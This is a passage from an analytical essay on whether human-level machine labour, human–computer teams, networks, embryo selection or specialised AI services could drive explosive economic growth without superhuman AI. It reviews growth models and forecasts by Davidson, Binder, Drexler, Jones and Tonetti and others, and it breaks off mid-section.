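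Nobody is close to emulating a human brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues reported in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) that no one had yet recorded the activity of any animal's whole brain at the level of single neurons. They consider the lack of experimental data a bigger obstacle than computing power. For animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as fruit flies, they think a faithful emulation might be possible within the decade for a few hundred million dollars. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fruit fly, and a human has about a million times as many.

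In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate that imaging a mouse brain to map its wiring would cost $200–300 million, and that paying people to check the traced connections would cost another $7–21 billion. At the same cost per neuron, checking a human brain would cost $14–42 trillion, so a human emulation will have to wait until software does nearly all the checking. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away.

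Machine learning will therefore probably produce general machine labour first, and its abilities are much more uneven. Binder (2026) writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that AI systems have begun to produce original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics, yet run a small shop the way a child runs a lemonade stand. When such systems can do nearly every job, they will probably be far better than people at many of them. Emulation is still a useful thought experiment because it separates the effect of more workers from the effect of better ones.

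### An economy that grows by building machines

The simplest model of machine labour leaves people out of production. Output comes only from capital, which now includes the robots and computers that do the work:

growth = investment share × output per unit of capital − depreciation

If each dollar of capital produces 40 cents of output a year, an economy that invests 20% of its output and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year grows at 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year. If it instead invested half of its output and each dollar of capital produced two dollars a year, it would grow at 0.5 × 2 − 0.05, or 95% a year, and output would double in just over a year.

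| Output per dollar of capital each year | 20% invested | 50% invested |
|---|---|---|
| $0.40 | 3% growth | 15% growth |
| $2.00 | 35% growth | 95% growth |

Making capital more productive makes a larger difference than investing more. But the model also assumes that capital stays equally productive however much of it there is, which isn't true of today's economy. If the number of workers and the state of technology are fixed, and capital earns a third of all income, doubling the capital raises output by only about 26%, because there are not enough people to use the new machines. Output per dollar of capital falls from 40 cents to 25 cents, and growth at 20% investment drops from 3% to almost nothing. This drop doesn't happen if the new capital includes machines that can do the workers' jobs.

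Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe output per unit of capital in an economy where machines do all the work as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. They conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not, because other limits on research could remain. In their analysis, machines that copy themselves are therefore enough for dramatic growth, and machines that improve themselves would make it faster still. They also point out that the machines need not be cheap at first. Wages rise as an economy grows, so if machines can do all human work at some fixed cost, employers will eventually find that cost worth paying.

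Hanson used the same kind of model in a later blog post, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*. He wrote that factories can already double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, but that the slow growth of the human workforce holds the economy back. He thought that with a substitute for nearly all workers, the economy could plausibly double every month or so.

Doubling output every month seems much too fast for present technology. Even if the economy reinvested everything, each dollar of capital would have to produce more than eight dollars a year. In 2022 American manufacturing produced only about 50 cents per dollar of capital, according to official figures in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which implies a doubling time of about two years.

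### How likely explosive growth is

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the first full case that machine labour might cause a transition this century. His *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) defined explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30% a year. At 30%, output doubles about every 2.6 years. This threshold is far lower than Hanson's monthly doubling, which would multiply output about 4,000-fold in a year.

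In his main argument, Davidson replaces the people in Kremer's loop of people and ideas with AI systems. He also found that models designed for modern growth, which have no such loop, typically predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour well enough. In many of these models, it is enough that some number of machines, perhaps a very large one, can make up for any missing worker, so some of the machines could be individually worse than people.

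He put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by 2100 at more than 30%, and the chance that it would then cause explosive growth at more than a third, which gives more than 10% overall. He cites a survey in which every expert thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. But the survey showed them only twentieth-century growth and did not mention advanced AI, so it is weak evidence about how such AI would affect growth.

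Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) weigh three arguments for explosive growth against nine objections in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, and put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. One of their arguments adds numbers to Davidson's loop. Using an estimate of how quickly ideas are getting harder to find, they calculate that growth accelerates if doubling all workers and capital raises output by at least 60% without any new ideas. Duplicating every factory and its workers should raise output by about 100%, so the condition could hold even with considerable diminishing returns.

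Another of their arguments leaves technology fixed and considers only how cheap digital workers would have to be. For the economy to grow by 30% a year just by building more of them, each may cost at most

$$\$150{,}000 \times s^{10/7}$$

where $s$ is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. At 20% the limit is $15,000. They then estimated the actual cost from 2023 chip prices and a guess that the brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations per second. This also came to $15,000, so their estimate falls exactly on the threshold. If matching a brain takes ten times as much computing, explosive growth looks unlikely at those prices. They expected the price of computing to halve about every two and a half years, which would close a tenfold gap in about eight years. Robot bodies would add to the cost.

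The remaining argument is that a rapid burst of automation could cause an enormous one-time rise in output, although the tasks machines still could not do would limit it.

*GATE* (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI, links economic growth to spending on AI. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital, computer chips, and research into better chips and software. Some of the computing power goes into training, which determines how many kinds of task AI can do, and the rest runs copies of the AI, which determines how much of that work gets done. The extra output pays for more chips.

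Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in their model can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and passes 30% when AI can do between 50% and 70%. They then add three assumptions that slow growth: AI developers capture little of the benefit they create, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and displaced workers never find other work. Under these assumptions, growth is still 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated, and becomes explosive at around full automation.

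The model's nearer predictions are less convincing. It predicted growth of 23% for 2027, which its developers call extremely unlikely to be correct. It also implied that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, 50 times the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate data centres. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* acknowledges that the model also makes the unrealistic assumption that software without robots can replace workers in every task. The simulations show that explosive growth can still occur under several changes to the assumptions, but they are not a good guide to when it would happen.

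### The industrial explosion

Growth models treat capital as a single quantity, so they don't show how long it takes to build steelworks and power stations. Forethought, a research organisation, studied this physical process and described three stages. First, AI systems direct human manual workers and raise physical output perhaps tenfold. Robot factories then build more robot factories, and eventually very small machines take over production. Davidson and a co-author estimated that the stock of robots would at first double in about a year, and that the doubling time could fall to weeks or days. They based that limit on animals with brains, such as rats, which can double their numbers in about six weeks, and fruit flies, which can do so in days.

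The first estimate relies partly on superhuman AI. It starts from the two years that the manufacturing figures imply and shortens this by assuming that very capable AI would make the factories two to four times as productive. Robots also get cheaper as firms make more of them. If every three doublings halve the cost of robots and so double their growth rate, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the whole series adds up to only six years, though physical limits would end the growth sooner.

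Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), ran the strictest test of whether human-level machines are enough. He assumed full automation but no other new technology and no superintelligence. His fuller calculation, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses American government tables that record what about 400 industries buy from one another, how much equipment they hold and how quickly it wears out. John von Neumann had worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such industries can grow together if they reinvest everything.

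| Costs and delays included, each added to those above | Doubling time, plants running as now | Doubling time, plants running every hour |
|---|---|---|
| None, labour is free | 1.1 years | 6 months |
| Robots and computers | 1.2 years | 7 months |
| More expensive mining and energy | 1.4 years | 7 months |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 1.5 years | 9 months |
| Some output goes to consumption | 3 years | 1.2 years |

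The robots themselves cost little. If one costs $30,000 and replaces labour worth $30 an hour around the clock, it pays for itself in about six weeks. The factories, machine tools and power supply take much longer to reproduce.

Even the slowest case in the table, growth of 26% a year, is a major acceleration, although it falls just short of Davidson's threshold. But these figures describe an economy already reorganised for growth. Machinery would have to rise from about 1% of output to 17%, and construction from 5% to 20%. Binder expects the change to take several years, and the first doubling of electricity generation to take about four.

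Robot production also starts from a small base. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production was doubling every six months and would reach about 16 million a year by 2030 if that rate continued, but such fast growth is easier when output is small. Output of robotic arms, a more established product, was doubling only every eight years.

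These estimates are less independent than they look. Davidson and Binder have worked for the same funder, which also supported Erdil and Besiroglu's review, and Binder suggested one of the methods Forethought used. Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder for Forethought's podcast in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*. The person who reposted the episode on an online forum thinks Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is. That seems right, because Binder assumes that people build an automated economy and calculates how fast it could grow.

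### Energy, materials and land

Growth on this scale must eventually run out of some resource. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the sunlight reaching Earth carries about a thousand times as much power as people use, and that buildings and cities cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. Output might therefore grow roughly a hundredfold before energy or land stopped it, even if nobody learned to use them more efficiently. This would take almost 18 years at 30% a year, but less than seven months if output doubled every month, so Hanson's new growth mode would be very short without better technology.

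A fixed supply of land could also slow growth long before stopping it. In one version of their model, Trammell and Korinek assume that natural resources account for 5% of income. Long-run growth is then the rate of technological progress divided by 0.05, so progress of 1% a year gives growth of 20%. Today the same progress gives growth of about 1.5%. Machine labour multiplies the effect of new technology in this version, but growth would eventually stop if technological progress did. This qualifies the claim that human-level machines are enough, though it matters little for the first few doublings.

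Oil would run short sooner. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that building an economy four times larger with present methods would largely exhaust the world's reserves. Switching to solar power with batteries would cut the maximum growth rate from 79% a year to 45%, and switching to nuclear power would cut it to 50%. The solar figure is probably too high, because it assumes only four hours of battery storage, and Binder agreed with a commenter that this isn't enough. Metals are a smaller problem, since mining is about 1% of output and even large increases in its cost would do little to slow the rest of the economy.

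Computer chips may be a more serious bottleneck. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader doubted that money alone could quickly expand an industry as complex as advanced chip-making. Binder replied that chips make up a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, but he had not studied the question in detail. His reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because a small industry can still take years to expand.

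### Regulation and demand

Governments could ban or heavily restrict machine labour. Erdil and Besiroglu think such controls would work about as well as nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. They point out that smugglers defeated England's attempt to keep its industrial machinery from leaving the country between the 1780s and the 1840s. But England was restricting exports while using the machinery freely at home. Nuclear power supports their view less well, because regulation limited a useful technology in many countries at once. They reply that the rewards from AI would be far larger.

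Binder argues that a ban would have to hold nearly everywhere, because any country that allowed the robots would become much richer and militarily stronger within a few years. This is a good argument against a permanent worldwide ban, but it doesn't show that growth would be fast, because ordinary rules on planning, safety and liability could delay every factory and power station. In his calculations, though, a four-year construction time lengthens the doubling time only from about 11 months to 17, so delays alone would have to be extreme to keep growth near today's rate.

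Low demand is a deeper problem. One commenter on Binder's work wondered "who is buying a car every other day?" If people kept control of the economy and wanted only a limited amount of goods, they would stop investing in new factories. Binder replies that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. At the growth rate he estimates for an economy that reinvests half its output, reaching that level would take only about five and a half years. After that, the boom would depend on new wants or on rivalry between companies and states.

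Economists usually assume that people keep wanting more, though each addition matters less to them. Under the standard version of that assumption, Trammell and Korinek show that saving could not fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating. Saving could fall that fast only if people's willingness to postpone consumption for a higher return declined quickly enough as they got richer. Nobody has observed people at such incomes, so it is hard to say whether it would. The objection is therefore stronger against decades of explosive growth than against a few years of it.

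### What this view assumes

For human-level machines to cause an accelerating transition, all of the following have to be true:

1. Machines can do nearly all the work in the economy, including physical work and the making of more machines.
2. A machine worker costs little enough to pay for its own replacement quickly.
3. Doubling the machines, factories and materials together comes close to doubling output, at least for several doublings. Otherwise the machines or other technology must keep improving.
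4. The owners of the machines reinvest a large share of what they produce.
5. At least one large economy allows this to happen.

None of these premises mentions a machine more capable than the best people.

### Are billions of fast copies already superhuman?

Someone could reply that a few billion human-level machines would together be a superhuman mind. Each could also run faster than a person, which Vinge would already have called weakly superhuman. Together they could complete projects that no individual could, but an aircraft manufacturer can do that too. If a large group of ordinary minds counts as superhuman, then humanity was already superhuman when it invented farming and industry, and the claim that a singularity requires superhuman minds becomes true but uninformative.

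Machine workers would have advantages that human groups lack, partly because firms could copy the most skilled ones. A firm could train one machine until it equalled the best engineer in the world and then make a million copies, all ready to start work at once.

But a workforce of billions of copies would be a result of rapid growth, so it could not start that growth. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computers could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the American labour force. The number of simulated workers would have to double five times to exceed three billion.

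Research could be an exception because so few people do it. If about one person in a thousand works in research, the world has roughly 8 million researchers, and 100 million machines of equal ability would outnumber them about twelve to one. Together, these machines might well make discoveries at a superhuman pace from their first year. Anyone who calls the group superhuman for that reason accepts Hanson's main point, because no single machine would have to be more capable than the best people.

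## Routes that need no general AI

Machine labour could speed up growth repeatedly because factories could build more machines quickly, and those machines could help to make better ones. Other routes to a singularity need a similar input. An input that people can multiply quickly could raise growth once, even if it never improves itself. To keep accelerating growth, it also has to improve the process that produces it, and the cycle has to keep getting shorter.

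Vinge listed three alternatives to superhuman computers: networks that "wake up" together with their users, links between brains and computers, and biological improvement of the human intellect. None needs a purely artificial mind, but he chose them because they lead to superhuman intelligence. They are evidence that a singularity is possible without superhuman intelligence only if a milder version of one of them would be enough.

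### Human–computer teams and interfaces

Vinge called work on interfaces and networks "intelligence amplification" and thought it "a much easier road" to superhuman minds than AI. Human brains already embody solutions to the hardest problems, so engineers could extend them instead of having to work out what a mind is and build one. He counted any improvement in people's access to information as a kind of gain in intelligence. He reckoned that in 1993 someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test.

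One of his proposals was to let teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. Such teams have competed since the late 1990s, and for some years the best of them could beat the best programs. Programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. In chess, at least, amplification gave people only a temporary advantage over machines working alone.

A direct link to the brain might keep the person useful for longer. Vinge thought that even 100 bits per second would help stroke patients, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million. But surgeons would have to place an enormous number of electrodes very precisely, and adding a channel beside the brain's existing ones would be much harder. He suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could develop around the connection.

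It is also unclear how much a faster link would help. In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* (2007), the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen calculates that a 10,000-byte letter that spent a month on horseback travelled at about 0.03 bits per second, while fibre-optic cables carry billions, a 100-billion-fold improvement. But reading the letter still takes about seven minutes, so the time from sending it to having read it has fallen only about 6,000-fold, and faster cables can't reduce it further. A brain interface would have to speed up understanding as well as delivery.

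Better tools help researchers design better tools, which creates a feedback loop. Sandberg describes a growth model in which, with a fixed number of researchers, growth accelerates towards infinity if two exponents add up to more than 1. One measures how much existing knowledge helps research, and the other how much equipment helps. If the first is 0.4, Kremer's estimate for modern times, the second has to be above 0.6. Doubling the same researchers' equipment would then have to increase their output of new technology by more than half.

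That seems too much to expect of equipment that people operate. A laboratory that bought every scientist a second microscope would not make 50% more discoveries. The figure becomes more plausible as equipment does more of the scientists' thinking, but then the route is turning into AI. People are the slowest part of the process, because manufacturers can copy the tools but not the people who use them.

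Ordinary tools create neither AI nor superhuman minds. Vinge thought that with a sufficiently intimate interface the user might count as superhuman.

### Networks and collective intelligence

People might also become more capable together without changing much individually. The cyberneticist Valentin Turchin used the term "metasystem transition" for the emergence of a new level of organisation that controls what used to be separate systems. The standard example is the evolution of animals and plants from single cells. Sandberg explains that at first the new level coordinates its parts only crudely. The parts then specialise, often until they can't survive alone, and control becomes more effective. A future transition might join much of humanity into a "super-organism".

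This is more an analogy than a forecast. Sandberg calls the theory largely qualitative, because it doesn't define a transition without a detailed model of the parts. It also leaves open whether similar conditions would produce similar kinds of organisation.

Heylighen proposes a more specific mechanism based on "stigmergy", in which individuals cooperate through the marks they leave in a shared environment. An ant that finds food leaves a scent trail, which other ants follow and strengthen. Most Wikipedia contributors never talk to one another, but each responds to the text others have left. A good shared medium lets one person's solution reach others, who improve it. Some of their improvements make the medium itself better, which speeds up the next round of improvements.

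He illustrates the acceleration with two equations by Andrey Korotayev and colleagues:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = a(bT - N)N \qquad\qquad \frac{dT}{dt} = cNT$$

Here $N$ is population, $T$ is technology, and $bT$ is the number of people that technology can support. As long as population stays close to that limit, $N$ and $T$ both grow at a rate of about $cN$, so growth is hyperbolic, as in Kremer's theory. The equations account for over 99% of the variation in world population from 500 BC to 1962. Heylighen suggests that the loop has continued since then, with "human potential" (health, wealth, education and IQ) growing in place of the number of people.

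The argument depends heavily on this substitution, because if $N$ is constant, the second equation gives a constant growth rate. Doubling that rate three times would require the average person to contribute eight times as much to innovation. Better health and schooling are unlikely to achieve that, though better organisation might achieve part of it. Heylighen admits that human potential is hard to measure. His date for the singularity, around 2040, comes from other people's extrapolations of computing, population and financial data, so it does not test his mechanism.

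The result also depends on how much each new participant adds. By one common rule, the value of a network grows with the square of the number of users, so doubling the number of users doubles the benefit to each. In an exchange that Sandberg recounts, Ray Kurzweil objected that the Internet's value to him grows only with the logarithm of the number of users. Growing from one million to ten million users would then make a network only 17% more valuable to each. Under this logarithmic rule, progress still accelerates but never becomes infinite, as with the two formulas for city growth.

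Heylighen thinks the slowest step is social. The Internet grew too quickly to develop efficient rules and institutions, so a discovery that could help everyone within days will more likely get lost among irrelevant material. Someone still has to notice it, check it and persuade others to use it.

History since the 1990s is a fairly good test of this route. Vinge thought the Internet was progressing faster than the other projects he listed and "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". It has since reached most of the world's people, yet world output has grown more slowly than Roodman's curve implies. Growth might have been even slower without the Internet, and institutions may yet catch up. But most of the increase in users has already happened, so any further increase will be smaller.

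Heylighen expects the network to become a "global brain" with intelligence that people today cannot imagine. His main evidence is that frequently used links grow stronger on the web, much as frequently used connections do in a brain. Ant trails also grow stronger with use, but they don't turn an ant colony into a superhuman mind. His global brain also relies on swarms of software agents to search and draw conclusions, so it includes a good deal of specialised AI. A better-organised scientific community would need neither AI nor a superhuman mind, but the case that it would lead to explosive growth is much weaker.

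### Selecting embryos for intelligence

Biological enhancement would improve the researchers themselves. The most developed proposal is embryo selection, in which a clinic fertilises several eggs, predicts each embryo's intelligence from its DNA, and implants the one with the highest prediction. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) found that this would probably have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over 50 years, and that large effects could accumulate over several generations.

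*Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an online cost-benefit analysis, extends their work with methods from 2016 and 2017. It puts the most that parents could gain by choosing the best of ten embryos at about 9 IQ points. A standard formula gives nearly the same answer:

$$15 \times \sqrt{0.33/2} \times 1.54 \approx 9.4$$

The first number is the standard deviation of IQ. The second, 0.33, is the share of the variation in intelligence scores that common genetic variants can explain, and the formula halves it because siblings differ less than strangers. The last, 1.54, is how many standard deviations above the average the best of ten random draws usually lies. Choosing from 100 embryos would raise it to 2.51, and the gain to only about 15 points.

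These figures are based on a predictor that captures all the predictive information in the common variants. Actual predictors may be much less accurate. USC Dornsife's *Embryo selection aimed at ensuring health, intelligence of children scrutinized* describes a study that compared genetic selection with choosing one of ten embryos at random. In most cases, selection reduced disease risk only slightly, and the size of the reduction was highly uncertain. This is only indirect evidence about selection for predicted cognitive ability, which at least one company already offers.

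Even a modest gain in IQ could matter for research, because raising the average has its largest proportional effect on the number of very able people. If every child gained 9 points, the share of people with an IQ above 145 would rise about sixfold, from 0.14% to 0.82%. But if only 1% of parents used the technique, the number of such people would rise by just 5%.

In principle, embryo selection could create a feedback loop, because more capable geneticists could find better ways to select embryos. But each cycle would take at least 25 to 30 years, since the children have to grow up and train. If every 30-year generation doubled the economy's output, growth would be only 2.3% a year, below today's rate. Growth of 30% a year, Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, would require each generation to multiply output about 2,600-fold.

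Scientists might shorten part of the cycle by making eggs and sperm from embryonic cells. They could then run several rounds of selection in the laboratory before any child was born. This might produce people more capable than anyone who has ever lived, like the specially bred geniuses that Good imagined. Such people would have superhuman intelligence without AI, but they would still have to grow up before they could improve the technique, so childhood would be the slowest step.

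### Specialised AI systems

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks AI could automate its own development without anyone building a general agent. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, calls the result "comprehensive AI services". His argument is short:

1. Advances in AI make it possible to automate human tasks, a few at a time.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
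3. Advances in AI therefore make it possible to automate those parts too, which brings further advances.

Several AI systems could together make better components for the next set of systems, without any one of them having to improve itself. One might search for better network designs while others develop training methods, design chips or test new products. Drexler pointed out that in 2019 programs could already search for better network designs, although people had to define what to search through. He expected that job, and any fundamental innovation, to depend on human insight for some time. The human work would be the slowest step at first, though even partial automation would help people test their ideas faster.

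Machine researchers would have a great advantage because firms can copy them. Sandberg restates a model by Ray Solomonoff in which machines need to match people in only one field, computer science. The field spends a fixed sum on machine researchers each year. Computing power per dollar doubles every four years at first, and the doubling time is inversely proportional to the total number of human and machine researchers.

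If a year's spending at the starting price buys as many machine researchers as there are human ones, progress in the model reaches infinity after about four and a half years. With a tenth of the money, this takes 11 years, and with a hundredth, a little over 21. The model assumes that doubling the number of researchers always doubles the speed of progress and, like the speed explosion, leaves out the time needed to build chips. Still, because copying feeds back into research, a budget 100 times smaller makes the process take less than five times as long.

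This route avoids general AI only if the term means a single system that is general by itself. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, slides for a 2019 workshop, Drexler wrote that "automated service development is general intelligence". A complete set of services would surpass people at nearly every task, although no single system in it could. He still holds this view, and his later restatement, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, describes intelligence as "a resource, not an entity". By most definitions, the route ends in superhuman general AI. But the acceleration could begin long before that, while the systems were specialised and people still did part of the research.

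In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that services could compete with a unified system, because many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his critique, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he can't see how separate services would share that work. He adds that people use the same mental faculties for most tasks, so building those faculties once is probably more efficient. He still finds it plausible that services will replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman system. He and Drexler therefore disagree mainly about what happens after the first acceleration.

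The critics were closer to the truth about how AI would develop. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay published more than four years after the report, argues that the report overlooked foundation models, which developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks. In the essay's hypothetical example, automating each task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion to build and another $1 billion to adapt to each task.

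| Tasks automated | Separate systems | One adapted model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.01 trillion |
| 1,000 | $1,000 trillion | $2 trillion |

Separate systems would automate tasks slowly, from the most profitable to the least, while a general model could automate most of them at once. How suddenly this happens depends on how much more computing a model needs to do nearly all valuable tasks rather than just a few. The essay's guess is between five and ten orders of magnitude. It still predicts some specialisation, because smaller models cost less to run.

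Drexler (2023) accepted much of this in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, a review of his own forecasts. He had expected specialised systems but acknowledged that a single general technology turned out to translate, write code and answer medical questions. He also thought general agents might be easier to build than he had believed.

Later evidence supports Drexler's feedback loop better than his description of the systems in it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems, which speeds up its work, though no system can yet design and develop its successor alone. As Drexler predicted, people are gradually handing over the research, but the systems taking it over are mostly versions of a few general models. Developers seem to have chosen generality because it was cheaper. Specialised services therefore now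 look like an unlikely route to a singularity, although this doesn't show that they could not have produced one.

### One transition or a series

| Route | Can people multiply it quickly? | Does it improve its own production? | What it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human–computer teams | the tools, but not the people | yes, as fast as people can learn | one transition |
| Networks | most of the growth in users is over | yes, but institutions lag behind | part of one transition |
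| Embryo selection | no | yes, about once a generation | a slow rise over centuries |
| Specialised AI | yes | yes, if it covers AI research | a series |

These judgements are rough, and the one about human–computer teams is the least certain. Farming and industry are reasons not to dismiss such teams, since neither depended on an input that anyone could copy overnight. A similar change could happen again, but it would probably take decades, because people would have to learn new skills and rebuild their institutions.

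Combining the first three routes would help somewhat, because more capable people would make better use of good tools and better networks would spread their discoveries. If each route stopped short of creating superhuman minds, the combination would be the best candidate for a singularity that needs neither AI nor superhuman intelligence. But people would still have to learn each new technique, so the economy could hardly reorganise itself every few weeks, as later transitions in a series would require.

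Specialised AI systems can pass on knowledge faster than people can, even if none of the systems is general. Once one system has learned a task, a million others can do it the same day because, as Drexler notes, AI systems can download knowledge that people pass on through instruction and study.

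## Why an economy that is only partly automated may not take off

A million machines that can all do the same task may add little to output if every product also needs work that only people can do. Most economists who expect AI to raise growth slowly rely on this point. They can accept that machines will far surpass people at many things, because in their models growth depends mainly on how many tasks machines can do. Moll and Imas (2026) write in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they consider 4–5% annual growth a reasonable baseline for the next 10–15 years. People at AI companies often expect far more. Moll and Imas quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, on growth of 10–15% a year, and an Anthropic researcher who talks of the economy doubling in the 2030s.

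The argument in its present form comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In their model, AI takes over tasks in both production and research at a pace the modellers set. Growth can explode if AI takes over all the tasks in both. Otherwise, as *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises their result, the sectors that are hardest to improve keep growth within bounds. The underlying idea appeared earlier in a 1993 model by Michael Kremer, in which one bad step can ruin a whole product. He named the model after the rubber O-rings whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

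### Two tasks that need each other

Consider a firm that sells fitted kitchens. Designers draw the plans, fitters install the cupboards, and each group accounts for half of the firm's costs. Now suppose that software multiplies the output of designs by $x$ while the fitters work as before. The firm's output is then

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}x^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

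times what it was. Here $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When it is low, extra designs are nearly useless without more fitters. (At exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of $x$.)

| Output of designs | Firm's output, $\sigma = 0.3$ | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.25 times | 1.33 times | 1.4 times |
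| 10 times | 1.34 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 1.35 times | 2.0 times | 32 times |
| Infinite | 1.35 times | 2.0 times | infinite |

At $\sigma = 0.3$, going from ten times as many designs to infinitely many raises the firm's output by less than 1%. A machine that made both designers and fitters twice as fast would double output. If the whole economy works like this, machines that are twice as good as people at everything would raise output more than machines that are infinitely good at half of the work.

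### What perfect automation of some tasks would add

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same reasoning to the American economy. They call a task that production can't do without a weak link. In their formula, each task contributes a term that starts out equal to its share of income. With $\sigma$ below 1, the exponent on each task's output is negative, so making a task infinitely productive shrinks its term to zero. If this happens to tasks worth a share $s$ of output, the remaining terms add up to $1-s$, and output is multiplied by

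$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

| Work that becomes infinitely productive | $\sigma = 0.2$ | $\sigma = 0.3$ | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of output) | +0.5% | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| Cognitive work (a third of output) | +11% | +19% | +50% | 3.4 times |
| All but 5% of tasks | 2.1 times | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti use $\sigma = 0.3$. They assume that half of all labour is cognitive, so cognitive labour is worth about a third of output. They report that automating it perfectly would raise output by 18% (the exact figure is closer to 19%). The economy now grows by about that much every nine years.

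These estimates of the gains are probably too low even if the value of $\sigma$ is right, because the formula holds the amount of every other kind of work fixed and so assumes that office workers who lose their jobs don't move into other work. If they all became manual workers of ordinary ability, the manual workforce would double, and output would rise by about 48% instead of 19%.

The difference is much larger when people keep only 5% of tasks. People now earn about two thirds of all income, so if they all moved into tasks worth 5% of it, each of those tasks would have about 13 times as many workers. Output would then rise nearly 50-fold rather than 3.6-fold. Growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks, but a 50-fold rise is more than five doublings, and if it took 50 years, growth would average about 8% a year. A small set of tasks that machines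 can never do therefore rules out an endless series of accelerating transitions but still allows one large transition.

### Evidence that tasks are weak links

Nobody has measured $\sigma$ directly for all the tasks in an economy, but economists have estimated how easily capital replaces labour. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many such estimates that puts the value at 0.3, and other studies with values between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these as upper limits on $\sigma$ because firms also give machines new tasks when machines get cheaper, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than the tasks are.

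Spending on computers suggests that computing can't easily make up for a shortage of other things. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing were an easy substitute, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper. The share of American business income that goes to computing equipment rose from 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, but has since fallen to 3.0%.

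This is good evidence that computers and other inputs have been complements, but weaker evidence about general AI. Past computers could not install kitchens at any price, so making them cheaper did nothing for the fitters' half of the work. A machine that can do both halves removes the weak link, so $\sigma$ no longer affects how much the firm can produce.

### Measuring past automation

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much past growth came from automating tasks, using official accounts for American private business from 1950 to 2023, as well as for agriculture and several other sectors. These accounts don't record which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list tasks that each sector has always needed and that people could in principle do, then to estimate how far machines had taken over each task in each decade.

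By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year they took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did. Jones and Tonetti calculate that machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. If machines had improved as quickly after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened.

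The numbers depend heavily on ChatGPT. If it made automation look twice as fast as it was, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. In an earlier version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. The general conclusion that growth required machines to spread to new tasks is more believable than the exact percentage, since a better threshing machine does not help with typing or selling.

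### Simulating the next decades

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. Part of output pays for research, which produces ideas that improve machines faster than they improve people. Machines then become cheaper to use for some tasks that people had been doing, which raises output and pays for more research. The research equation has the same form as the one Kremer borrowed from Charles Jones, with spending in place of the number of people. Jones and Tonetti assume that ideas get harder to find at a fairly steep rate.

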